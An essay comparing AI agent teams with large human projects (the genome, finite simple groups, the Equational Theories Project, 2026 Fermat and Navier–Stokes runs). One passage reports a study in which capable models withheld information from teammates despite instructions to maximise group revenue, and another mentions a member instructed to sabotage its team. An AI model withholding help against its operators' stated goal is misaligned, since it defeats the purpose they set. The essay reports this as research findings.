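In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 Kimi K2 turbo agents build web applications. They found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and called this the most efficient size. But total tokens kept rising as they added agents to the same job, so eight agents used more tokens than one. This part of the study didn't measure the quality of the applications or how quickly the agents finished them, so it can't show whether the extra tokens were worthwhile.

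Wu and colleagues then borrowed another of Brooks's ideas, the surgical team, in which a few specialists support one person who directs the work. Their version used a coordinating agent and limited direct conversation among the others. It produced applications of similar quality to those from other systems and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer. Sending everything through one coordinator led to fewer conversations but made the other agents wait.

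### Expertise that the team does not use

A team can also fail when one member already knows the answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents hard questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. The members used different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in some teams. They discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. Depending on the set of questions, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member.

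Even when the agents were told which member had the most expertise, the team did not reach that member's level, whereas human groups usually do. The agents tended to look for a compromise between the expert and everyone else, and larger teams did worse. Because of this tendency to compromise, a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

Identical copies start out equally expert, but this problem can arise as soon as one learns something the others don't know. Pappu and colleagues tested this with an exercise about surviving after a yacht fire, in which agents ranked 15 items by usefulness. Some teams consisted of four copies of the same small model, and in one condition only one copy received the coast guard's reasons for its own ranking. These teams did substantially worse than the informed copy did alone. If one of the thousand mathematicians finds the right approach, the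 group could fail to adopt it after a discussion like this.

Discussion may be a poor way to combine the copies' work. Pappu and colleagues cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which nearly all the benefit of debating and then voting came from the vote. *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), by Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, examined how agents cooperate without a fixed protocol, and Pappu and colleagues report that collaborating models failed to outperform strong agents working alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) similarly reports that two models programming together did worse than one.

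### Copies compared with people

Some of these losses arise because team members are human. Copies of one program share training and vocabulary, need no salary and don't compete for promotion. They can also read a common database instead of holding meetings. Coordination losses measured in companies and laboratories could therefore be larger than those the thousand mathematicians would have.

Copying an AI agent removes most of the training time behind Brooks's law. A new programmer may need weeks to understand a project, but an owner can copy an agent that has already read the files, along with its context window. In the earlier example, the project would finish in 6.7 weeks instead of 10.7 with five such copies. The advantage fades as the copies work on different parts, because each gathers information that the others lack.

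Copies may not cooperate reliably. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in a setting where agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. All were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by doing so. Explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of models that had coordinated poorly, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information. Designers therefore can't assume that shared instructions are enough to make agents cooperate.

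With a common database, a thousand copies need only a thousand connections instead of one for every pair, but they still have to read what the database contains. If each copy writes a 1,000-token note for each hour of thinking, one hour's notes total a million tokens, enough to fill a large context window. A copy could instead search for the notes it needs, but it would have to know what to look for. The geometer whose problem depends on a trick from coding theory would have no reason to search for it. Krush's analysis tree helped the World team because she kept selecting what belonged in it.

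Agents might eventually communicate more efficiently than people can. At present they turn their reasoning into text for other agents to read, which takes time and loses detail. Kim and colleagues suggest that exchanging the models' internal numerical states instead could change the coordination overhead they measured. That would help with coordination, but some steps would still depend on others. In the Minecraft tasks, agents could not build the wall until the materials were in place, however well they communicated.

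The controlled tests are also far smaller than the cases of most interest. The tests of accuracy used teams of at most nine agents, whereas a 2026 run on Fermat's Last Theorem used a thousand. The decline in performance between four and eight agents shows that those teams were badly organised for their tasks, but not that a thousand agents with a good plan, separate lemmas and a proof assistant would do worse than eight.

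Even if copies lose as large a share of their time to coordination as people do, it delays them much less because they work faster. If they think and communicate fifty times as fast as people, a discussion that would take ten specialists an hour takes them 72 seconds.

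## How large human research projects divide their work

Large research projects, unlike the small tests of agent teams, show how people divide work when they have months or years to organise it. The Human Genome Project read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. About a hundred mathematicians took some thirty years to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. In the Equational Theories Project, volunteers and computer programs settled 22 million small questions about algebraic laws in seven months.

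| | Human Genome Project | Finite simple groups | Equational Theories Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1990 to 2003 | About 1955 to 1983, with a gap closed in 2004 | September 2024 to April 2025 |
| People | 20 centres for the draft, over 2,800 authors on the final paper | About 100 authors | Over 50 contributors |
| Output | About 3 billion letters | Tens of thousands of pages | 22,028,942 answers |
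| Unit of work | A stretch of DNA | A type of group | A batch of questions or a method |
| Main check | Repeated reading | Other specialists | Lean |
| Slowest part | Repetitive DNA | One type of group | About two dozen questions |

### The Human Genome Project

Scientists discussed reading the whole human genome at meetings between 1984 and 1986, and a committee of the US National Research Council endorsed the idea in 1988. Public agencies and charities then paid for the work. Centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China published a draft in 2001, and the project declared the sequence finished in 2003.

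The machines of the time could read only several hundred letters in a row, so the centres had to cut up the DNA. They first made copies of pieces 100,000 to 200,000 letters long and cut each piece with an enzyme. Two pieces that produced many fragments of the same length probably overlapped, so the scientists could map the order of the pieces before reading them. Making this map added only about 1% to the cost of sequencing. Most centres then concentrated on particular chromosomes, and a shared registry showed which pieces each centre had taken.

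To read a piece, a centre broke copies of it into short random fragments, read those, and had software join the ones that overlapped. If the machines read each letter c times on average, the share of letters they miss by chance is about

e^(−c)

If each letter is read once on average, the formula gives 37% of letters missed. With an average of eight readings, it gives 0.03%. The draft pieces had an average of 4.5 readings, which should have missed about 1% of letters but missed about 4%, probably because some stretches are harder to copy or read than others.

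Checking the sequence was as routine as reading it. Software estimated the chance of error for every letter, so a centre knew where to read again. The centre could also use the letters in a piece to calculate where the enzyme should have cut it, then compare those cuts with the measured fingerprint. This exposed pieces that a laboratory had mislabelled.

Output can grow very quickly when work divides this well. After the centres began installing new machines in June 1999, their output rose about eightfold in eight months. In June 2000 they were reading more than 1,000 letters a second around the clock.

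A few people still strongly influenced the result, mainly through the method and the software. The company Celera Genomics wanted to break up the entire genome at once and have computers reassemble it, using the public data as well as its own. The public project kept its map, partly because separate centres could then take responsibility for separate pieces. Near the end, Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, wrote the program to put more than 29,000 overlapping pieces together in about a month.

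Adding more machines of the same kind would not have finished the genome. More than half of it is repeated sequences, and a short reading from inside a long repeat could belong in many places. Researchers finished the last 8% or so only in 2022, after new machines could read much longer stretches. The sequence also left much of the biology unexplained. Estimates from the 2001 draft ranged from 30,000 to 40,000 protein-coding genes, whereas later counts are closer to 20,000.

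### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

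The mathematician Daniel Gorenstein called the project to classify the finite simple groups the "Thirty Years' War". According to Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, he dated its beginning to a lecture Richard Brauer gave at an international congress in 1954. Brauer's approach was to identify a simple group from a small part of it, the elements that commute with an operation that undoes itself when repeated. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every finite simple group outside the simplest family contains such an operation. Brauer's approach needed this result to cover every case.

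In 1972 Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step programme for the rest of the classification of finite simple groups, and spent much of the next decade persuading mathematicians to take on parts of it. The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some simple group is missing from the list of known groups and considers the smallest such group. Any smaller simple group inside it must be on the list, which severely limits the missing group's structure. Mathematicians divided up the possible structures and tried to show that each led to either a known group or a contradiction.

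These cases were much less alike than stretches of DNA, and the list kept changing. *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995) describes a "gold rush" between 1965 and 1974 that added 21 sporadic groups to the five already known. Mathematicians often predicted a group years before they could show it existed. They predicted the largest, the Monster, in 1973, and Robert Griess constructed it in 1980.

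A contradiction could mean that a group didn't exist or that the mathematician had made a mistake. *The Classification*, a page on the mathematician Mark Ronan's website, includes a group theorist's recollection of "disproving" the Rudvalis group, which does exist. A colleague later told him that he had also "disproved" it, assuming only that it contained a certain smaller group, which it does. The group theorist worried that somebody in the project might have "disproved" another real group that nobody had a strong reason to believe in. Two people working separately had reached the same false conclusion, so a vote between them would not have caught the error.

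The proof had no check comparable to rereading DNA. Referees and other specialists read the papers, but few people could judge any given part. If each of 500 papers had an independent 1% chance of a serious gap, the chance that all of them were free of serious gaps would be less than 1%. Aschbacher (2004), in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, recalls that the proof was already somewhat controversial in the 1980s because of its length and complexity.

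The proof did have a serious gap. *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) recounts that mathematicians announced the theorem in 1983, but the analysis of one type, the quasithin groups, turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. The list of groups didn't change, but two specialists had spent years on one case in a project that had involved about a hundred people. A small team has been rewriting the whole proof in a more unified form and had published seven volumes by 2018.

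Proof assistants now offer the kind of check this project lacked. A formal version would expose a missing case immediately, though somebody would still have to prove that case.

### The Equational Theories Project

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that the mathematician Terence Tao launched to try a new way of working together. The project was about operations that combine two things into a third, as addition does with numbers. Such an operation may obey laws, such as that the order doesn't matter (x ◇ y = y ◇ x). The organisers listed the 4,694 simplest laws, which use the operation at most four times, and asked for every pair whether the first law implies the second.

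One counterexample is enough to refute an implication. For example, the commutative law (order doesn't matter) does not imply the associative law (grouping doesn't matter), because taking the average of two numbers obeys the first but not the second. Averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, but averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

A finite operation is a table of results, and computers tested all 4.3 billion tables for sets of two to four elements in 165 hours of processor time. These tables refuted more than 13 million of the 13.9 million false implications. But there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables for five elements, so testing them all at the same rate would take more than a million years of processor time, or thousands of years if computers skipped tables that repeat another with the elements relabelled. Random samples of these tables refuted very little. Contributors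 did better by choosing special kinds of table, such as those with a rule of the form x ◇ y = ax + by.

Many answers also followed from others. For example, if law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying rules of logic, found enough of the true implications to derive the rest. Fewer than 600,000 of the 22 million answers needed their own entry in Lean.

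By mid-October 2024, weeks after the launch, 362 answers were still missing. Finding and formalising them took another six months. About two dozen false implications needed delicate, one-off constructions. The hardest took several contributors several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. A variant of the project that considered only finite sets still has one question and its mirror image unanswered, despite extensive efforts.

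The project listed its tasks publicly. A contributor claimed a task, scripts stopped others from claiming it, and Lean checked the submitted proof. Bolan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary mathematical collaborations, which usually have fewer than ten members who know each other and check one another's work. In this project, contributors did not have to trust or even understand the other parts. Many of their informal proofs contained substantial errors, but Lean's checks kept these out of the final result.

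A small group of maintainers still had to understand the project as a whole. They created the tasks, helped people who were stuck, and reviewed the definitions, which Lean cannot do. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists of a large experiment and say having too few maintainers at the start led to poor decisions. For example, contributors developed a theory of one kind of algebraic object before noticing that Lean's library already contained it.

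Tao and the other organisers chose this problem partly because it suited a large group of contributors. They could use a weak method on the easy questions and leave the hard ones to others. Bolan and colleagues point out that a traditional project usually has a few very hard problems, and that incomplete progress on them is difficult to turn into a clean partial result. The classification was closer to a traditional project, since even a case that one specialist could handle alone might take years.

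A thousand competent copies would probably have done most of the genome and equations projects faster than the people did, apart from the laboratory work. But the two dozen hard implications and the quasithin groups took longest, and extra workers could help with those only if one of them found the right construction or argument.

### Many modest contributions or a few important ones

These projects don't show how much science in general depends on exceptional people. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science owed much of its progress to astonishingly mediocre people. The Ortega hypothesis, named for this remark, holds that important discoveries depend on many modest ones. If it is true, a thousand copies of a competent reasoning system should be able to do much of what science needs.

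In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea by looking at which work physicists cited. They concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work on which later discoveries were based. Even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Spectator (1972) reported that 80% of the papers published in the journal *Physical Review* in 1962 had at most four citations in the 1966 index, and 47% had one or none.

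Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a much larger test on about 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly ten million of their references. They ranked the papers by citations within each field. In all four broad fields, papers in the top 1% cited other top papers more often than lower-ranked papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

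Scientists might cite famous papers simply because they are famous. To test this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from the previous year, which had not had time to become famous. The pattern was nearly the same. This doesn't rule out that the cited authors were already well known.

Citations show which work scientists mention, which may not be the work they needed. Someone who used de Prony's tables would have credited de Prony, not the people who did the sums. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that top papers also cite plenty of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it. Other critics have dismissed the earlier citation studies as products of faulty data and assumptions.

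The pattern also has two possible explanations. A few scientists may produce the important papers because they are much more able, in which case a thousand ordinary researchers would mostly add papers that few people use. Or success may depend heavily on chance, so that science needs many competent attempts to get a few important results. The copies would do much better in the second case. We can't tell from citation counts alone how much each explanation contributes.

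### Discoveries made more than once

Cases where several people independently made the same discovery also bear on whether individuals matter in science. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In a more modest case, Bellman and the team of Held and Karp found the same faster method for the travelling salesman problem. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that others would have made many apparently unique discoveries too if the first publication had not stopped them from continuing.

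Merton thought a scientific genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of other scientists. He and Elinor Barber studied the physicist Lord Kelvin and found that about thirty other people had, between them, also made at least 32 of his discoveries. Merton's view is close to what would have to be true for the thousand mathematicians, but some of the people who matched Kelvin were themselves among the best scientists of the century. Their work shows that another great scientist could replace Kelvin on a given problem, but not whether ordinary scientists could, however many there were.

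The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model in which blindfolded people each reach for a random apple on a tree. With 1,000 people and 1,000 apples, no one reaches for about 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. Several people can therefore often make the same discovery even if everyone works independently.

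With 3,000 people, only about 50 apples remain, but about 800 apples have two or more people reaching for them. Tripling the number of people increases the number of apples found by half, from 632 to 950. Copies could avoid most of this duplication by sharing a list of tasks, as the contributors to the Equational Theories Project did.

In the model, everyone can reach every apple. Lists of multiple discoveries cannot test that assumption, because an idea that only one person could have had would never appear on them. Even for the ideas on the lists, the second discoverer sometimes came years later, and an expert team could win a race during that delay.

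### When a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) estimated what leading scientists contribute by studying 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After a star died, their collaborators published 5% to 8% less on average, with papers weighted by quality, and the decline lasted. The loss should have faded if collaborators could have found equally good replacements.

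Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied which collaborators' output suffered most after 63 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly. They used the journals in which each pair had published to estimate how similar the collaborator's expertise was to the scientist's. High-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators with very similar expertise. The total number of papers fell more among those with similar or very different expertise than among those in between. Si and Wang suggest that close colleagues had lost a source of tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and rarely write down.

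The death of a leading scientist can affect a whole field differently from how it affects that scientist's collaborators. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. After the deaths, collaborators published fewer papers in those subfields, but other scientists published more. The working-paper version put that increase at 8.6% on average.

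Much of the new work came from people outside the subfield. It drew on different literature and was unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep others out. In some close-knit fields, the star's former collaborators could still discourage newcomers.

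A field can therefore do without one outstanding person more easily than that person's closest colleagues can. But the newcomers were often strong scientists too, so these deaths are weak evidence of what would happen if a field had no outstanding people at all. The results come from the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them to fields with very different teams, such as pure mathematics.

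A thousand copies of one program would not be deterred by a colleague's reputation the way people are. But because they share the same training, adding more copies would not have the same effect as outside scientists arriving with knowledge of a different literature.

### The burden of knowledge

As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more to reach its frontier. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. Newcomers can study for longer, which leaves less time for research, or they can specialise, in which case they need a team for problems that cross several areas. Jones found signs of both responses in patent records. Over time, inventors were older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in larger teams.

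Suppose a problem draws on six subjects and people are willing to study for six years. If each subject takes two years to learn, one person can master three, so two people can cover the problem. If each subject grows until it takes six years to learn, the same problem needs six people. The number of pairs who may have to talk to each other then rises from one to 15, and every newcomer takes time to train, which is the delay behind Brooks's law.

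A language model avoids much of this, because every copy starts with the same knowledge of all six subjects. The copies don't age or retire, so nobody has to train a new generation from the beginning. A single copy could attempt a problem that would take six specialists, without the explaining they would have to do. This advantage comes from breadth rather than speed or numbers.

Parts of the burden would remain. The model has learned mainly from what people have written down, so it could lack the tacit knowledge that a star's closest colleagues seem to lose. It must also read anything discovered since its training. If a thousand copies produce new results quickly, the growing literature may no longer fit into each copy's context window. The copies might then have to specialise much as people do, each reading only part of the new work.

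A system can also know a technique without thinking of it when a problem calls for it. The first participants in the Equational Theories Project did not know one useful technique, the theory of canonizers, until a later contributor introduced it. A system that had read widely might have proposed it on the first day. The participants did try the language models then publicly available, and one helped to settle every implication from a particular law. But on most of the difficult questions, the models produced no useful suggestions that the participants could not already propose. Those models had been trained on far more mathematics than any of the volunteers had read, though models have improved greatly since then.

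## AI agent teams and expert teams in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began reporting that teams of agents had finished work on the scale of large human projects. The companies chose the tasks and published most of the figures themselves, and people and agents never started at the same time with the same materials. Because computers checked much of the work, the results are easier to trust than any explanation of what made them possible.

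### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In August 2026, agents from the AI company Anthropic formalised a proof of the theorem by rewriting the argument in Lean. Published proofs skip steps that readers find obvious and cite results from older papers. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained only a small part of what Wiles relied on, so the agents had to supply the rest.

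The closest human comparison is a project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, funded from October 2024 to September 2029. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares his five-year grant with the agents' 11 days. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Imperial team does not aim to finish the proof by 2029. It plans to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, and to write general theorems that others can reuse. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions another human project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a community of mathematicians took about eighteen months to formalise a result by Peter Scholze.

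Anthropic used dozens of agents to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and wrote about six billion tokens between 7 and 17 August. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would need about 1.9 years to write that much. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. It is 13 million lines long, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

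The only mathematics or Lean that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told the agents which part to finish first. But the agents started from much earlier human work. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's argument, took the opening steps from the Imperial team's blueprint, and adapted 106 files from that team and from an older project on special cases of the theorem. De Prony's mathematicians had to find the formulas before anyone could divide up the sums. Here, mathematicians had already found the argument and its main stages, and the agents worked out the smaller divisions.

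Anthropic checked the proof unusually thoroughly. It recompiled every theorem, built the whole proof as a single Lean project and ran two outside checking programs on it. One of these confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, which is short enough for a person to check by eye. However, nobody has refereed the 13 million lines as mathematics, and the agents proved several famous results only in the special cases the argument needs.

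### What the dependency graph changed

The agents' first attempts failed. After some early success, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators had designed at Columbia University.

According to Chen and colleagues, the obvious way to share such a job, letting many agents fill gaps in the same set of files, fails for two reasons. Whenever a file changes, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, which is slow in a large project. The agents' edits also interfere with each other, so someone has to review and merge them one at a time.

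Prove2Me stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. An agent that cannot prove a theorem directly may submit a proof that assumes other statements, including ones nobody has proved yet. Each unproved statement becomes a new task, and the platform records the links between tasks in a dependency graph. For example, one agent might show that the Sensitivity Conjecture, a statement about many-dimensional cubes, follows mainly from three lemmas about matrices. Other agents can prove the lemmas without reading the proof of the conjecture. When every lemma has a proof, the platform marks the conjecture as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after publishing it, so work that relies on it stays valid.

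With this arrangement, agents can work at the same time on steps that depend on each other. Once someone has written down the statement of step five, one agent can prove it while another uses it to prove step six. After the statements are written, agents can prove them in any order. Several agents can therefore share a long chain of reasoning, even though it seems to call for one fast thinker because each step needs the result of the one before.

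The graph also reduced the time each agent spent catching up. In Ought's Relay game, reading the earlier notes could take up a player's whole ten-minute turn. An agent on Prove2Me can search for open tasks and needs to read only a statement and the definitions used in it. Each theorem has a plain-language description, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

When an agent guessed a lemma, other agents usually checked whether it was true before anyone tried to prove it, because any work that assumes a false lemma is wasted. These checks caught several false lemmas. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and a second found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Both agents were copies of the same model, so copies with different tasks and notes don't share every mistake.

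Dividing the work into separate tasks led to a lot of duplication. In an assessment that Anthropic published, the model estimated that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. In Steiner's terms this is process loss, but the agents had enough capacity to tolerate it.

Comparing the failed attempts with the successful run comes close to a test of organisation, but the later team had a small head start because about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

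### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

Anthropic published a second run in November 2026, which *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) calls a toy experiment. A team of 1,000 agents, running on an early version of the newer Fable 5.2, formalised the theorem in 28.7 hours. They used about two billion tokens, a third as many as the August team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

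These agents started much further along. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the final theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. It also gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the August run. A good list of milestones includes many of the decisions about how to divide the problem, so the agents did not have to make those decisions themselves.

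No researcher directed the work, although the software sent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The agents had ordinary programming tools, a shared database, and Git, which programmers use to combine changes. They didn't use Prove2Me. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine. In earlier tests on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, storage or processing power ran out. A grading program checked each proof the agents submitted.

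Anthropic appointed one agent as the leader and the other 999 as helpers, but let them organise themselves. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes what they did. Within ten minutes, the leader had set up database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It first gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The helpers considered 47 of the remaining 57 too hard for the time available, so the leader postponed those and moved almost everyone to the other ten. The team proved those ten in about 70 minutes, then returned to the harder ones. Later, the helpers increasingly created subtasks themselves and took them on without waiting for the leader.

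The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument relies on. One agent had estimated a less than 1% chance of finishing it. When little else remained, the leader assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the complete proof 18 minutes later.

The November team was about nine times as fast as the August team. It wrote roughly 19,000 tokens a second, compared with 6,300 in August, which accounts for a factor of about three. The rest of the speedup came from needing about a third as many tokens. The newer model, the list of milestones and the 47 lemmas could each account for part of that reduction.

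The 1,000 November agents averaged about 19 tokens a second each, well below the speed at which models usually write. They probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean, their tools or work to do, so not all of them were working at once.

### Navier–Stokes and Euler

The agents in both Fermat runs had a known proof to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had answered an open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question, which had been open for about 90 years, was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can later reach unlimited speed, at which point the equations break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

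According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the answer is yes. The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows. The fluid forms a vortex that narrows, stretches and spins ever faster, but its total energy stays finite.

No human team worked on the problem under similar conditions, so there is no direct comparison with experts. Mathematicians had been making progress on it for years, and many expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had just solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction.

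OpenAI divided its agents into groups, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the work on Navier–Stokes had used about 130 billion output tokens. A single copy of the model writing 100 tokens a second would take about 41 years to produce that many. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the work cost millions of dollars.

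The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. If 10,000 agents sent them, each averaged about 270 messages, or roughly one every 20 minutes. Most of the text was therefore the agents' own work rather than conversation, although reading each other's messages would also have taken time.

Researchers influenced the search at several points. They started agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some tried to prove that breakdown is impossible while others tried to produce a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations can break down even without an outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes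 and gave them the Euler solution.

The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that found the proof received this guidance. Partway through, the researchers replaced the model with a version that had received more training. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says OpenAI's mathematicians directed them.

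This guidance resembles Irina Krush's role in the game against Kasparov, where she picked out promising lines and drew everyone's attention to them. The agents came up with the ideas, but people decided which problem deserved most of the effort. It is unclear whether 10,000 agents would have made that choice themselves.

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the proof and verify it in Lean. Around 10 September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. By 22 September, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. The Clay Institute's rules require publication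 and a wait of at least two years before it can accept a proof. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The announcement led to a dispute over priority. OpenAI had started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumours came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently, by totally different means. The magazine noted that the full Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's.

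OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. Even without details, the rumours were useful to OpenAI because they suggested that problems of this kind were within reach and worth a large budget.

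### Results from single agents

In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection of mathematical results by the unreleased model. The agents reportedly attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results, a success rate of about 9%. Almost all of the results reportedly came from one agent given one prompt.

A comparison with human experts would depend on how hard people had already tried to solve these problems. Specialists have worked on some open problems for decades without solving them, while other problems have received hardly any attention. A mathematician who worked through the same 4,000 problems might also solve some fairly quickly, but would need years just to read them all carefully. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, while the others depend more on human checking.

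Using many agents helped here in a much simpler way than in the Fermat runs. The problems were separate, so OpenAI could run as many agents at once as it could afford, and they didn't need to cooperate. That increases the number of problems solved in a month, but it doesn't explain how one agent solved any particular problem.

### Software

Agent teams have also built large programs. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

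GCC, a free compiler that programmers have been developing since 1987, is still far better than the agents' compiler. It supports more languages and processors and produces faster programs. The 16 agents wrote about 140 million tokens in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set up the tests and the software that kept the agents running, but he did not write the compiler's code.

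At first the agents divided the work easily because each could pick a different failing test. Building Linux was harder to divide. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle only the rest. If the result failed to run, the fault had to be in that smaller set of files, so different agents could look for different faults. As with Prove2Me, more agents became useful only after someone found a way to divide the work.

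GCC also gave the agents a reliable example of correct behaviour. Agents that port an existing program to another language get even more help of this kind. One example is a port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust. The old version shows what each part of the new one should do, and many of its tests can carry over. Such a project is a good test of how well agents can carry out a large job, but it reveals little about whether they can design a program nobody has written before.

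### What did the work

The model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material all differed from case to case.

| Case | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | Known proof, human blueprint, 106 adapted files |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | 60 statements, 47 proved lemmas |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Included in a total for all problems | Published mathematics |
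| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | Published mathematics, Euler solution |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 140 million | Tests, an existing compiler |

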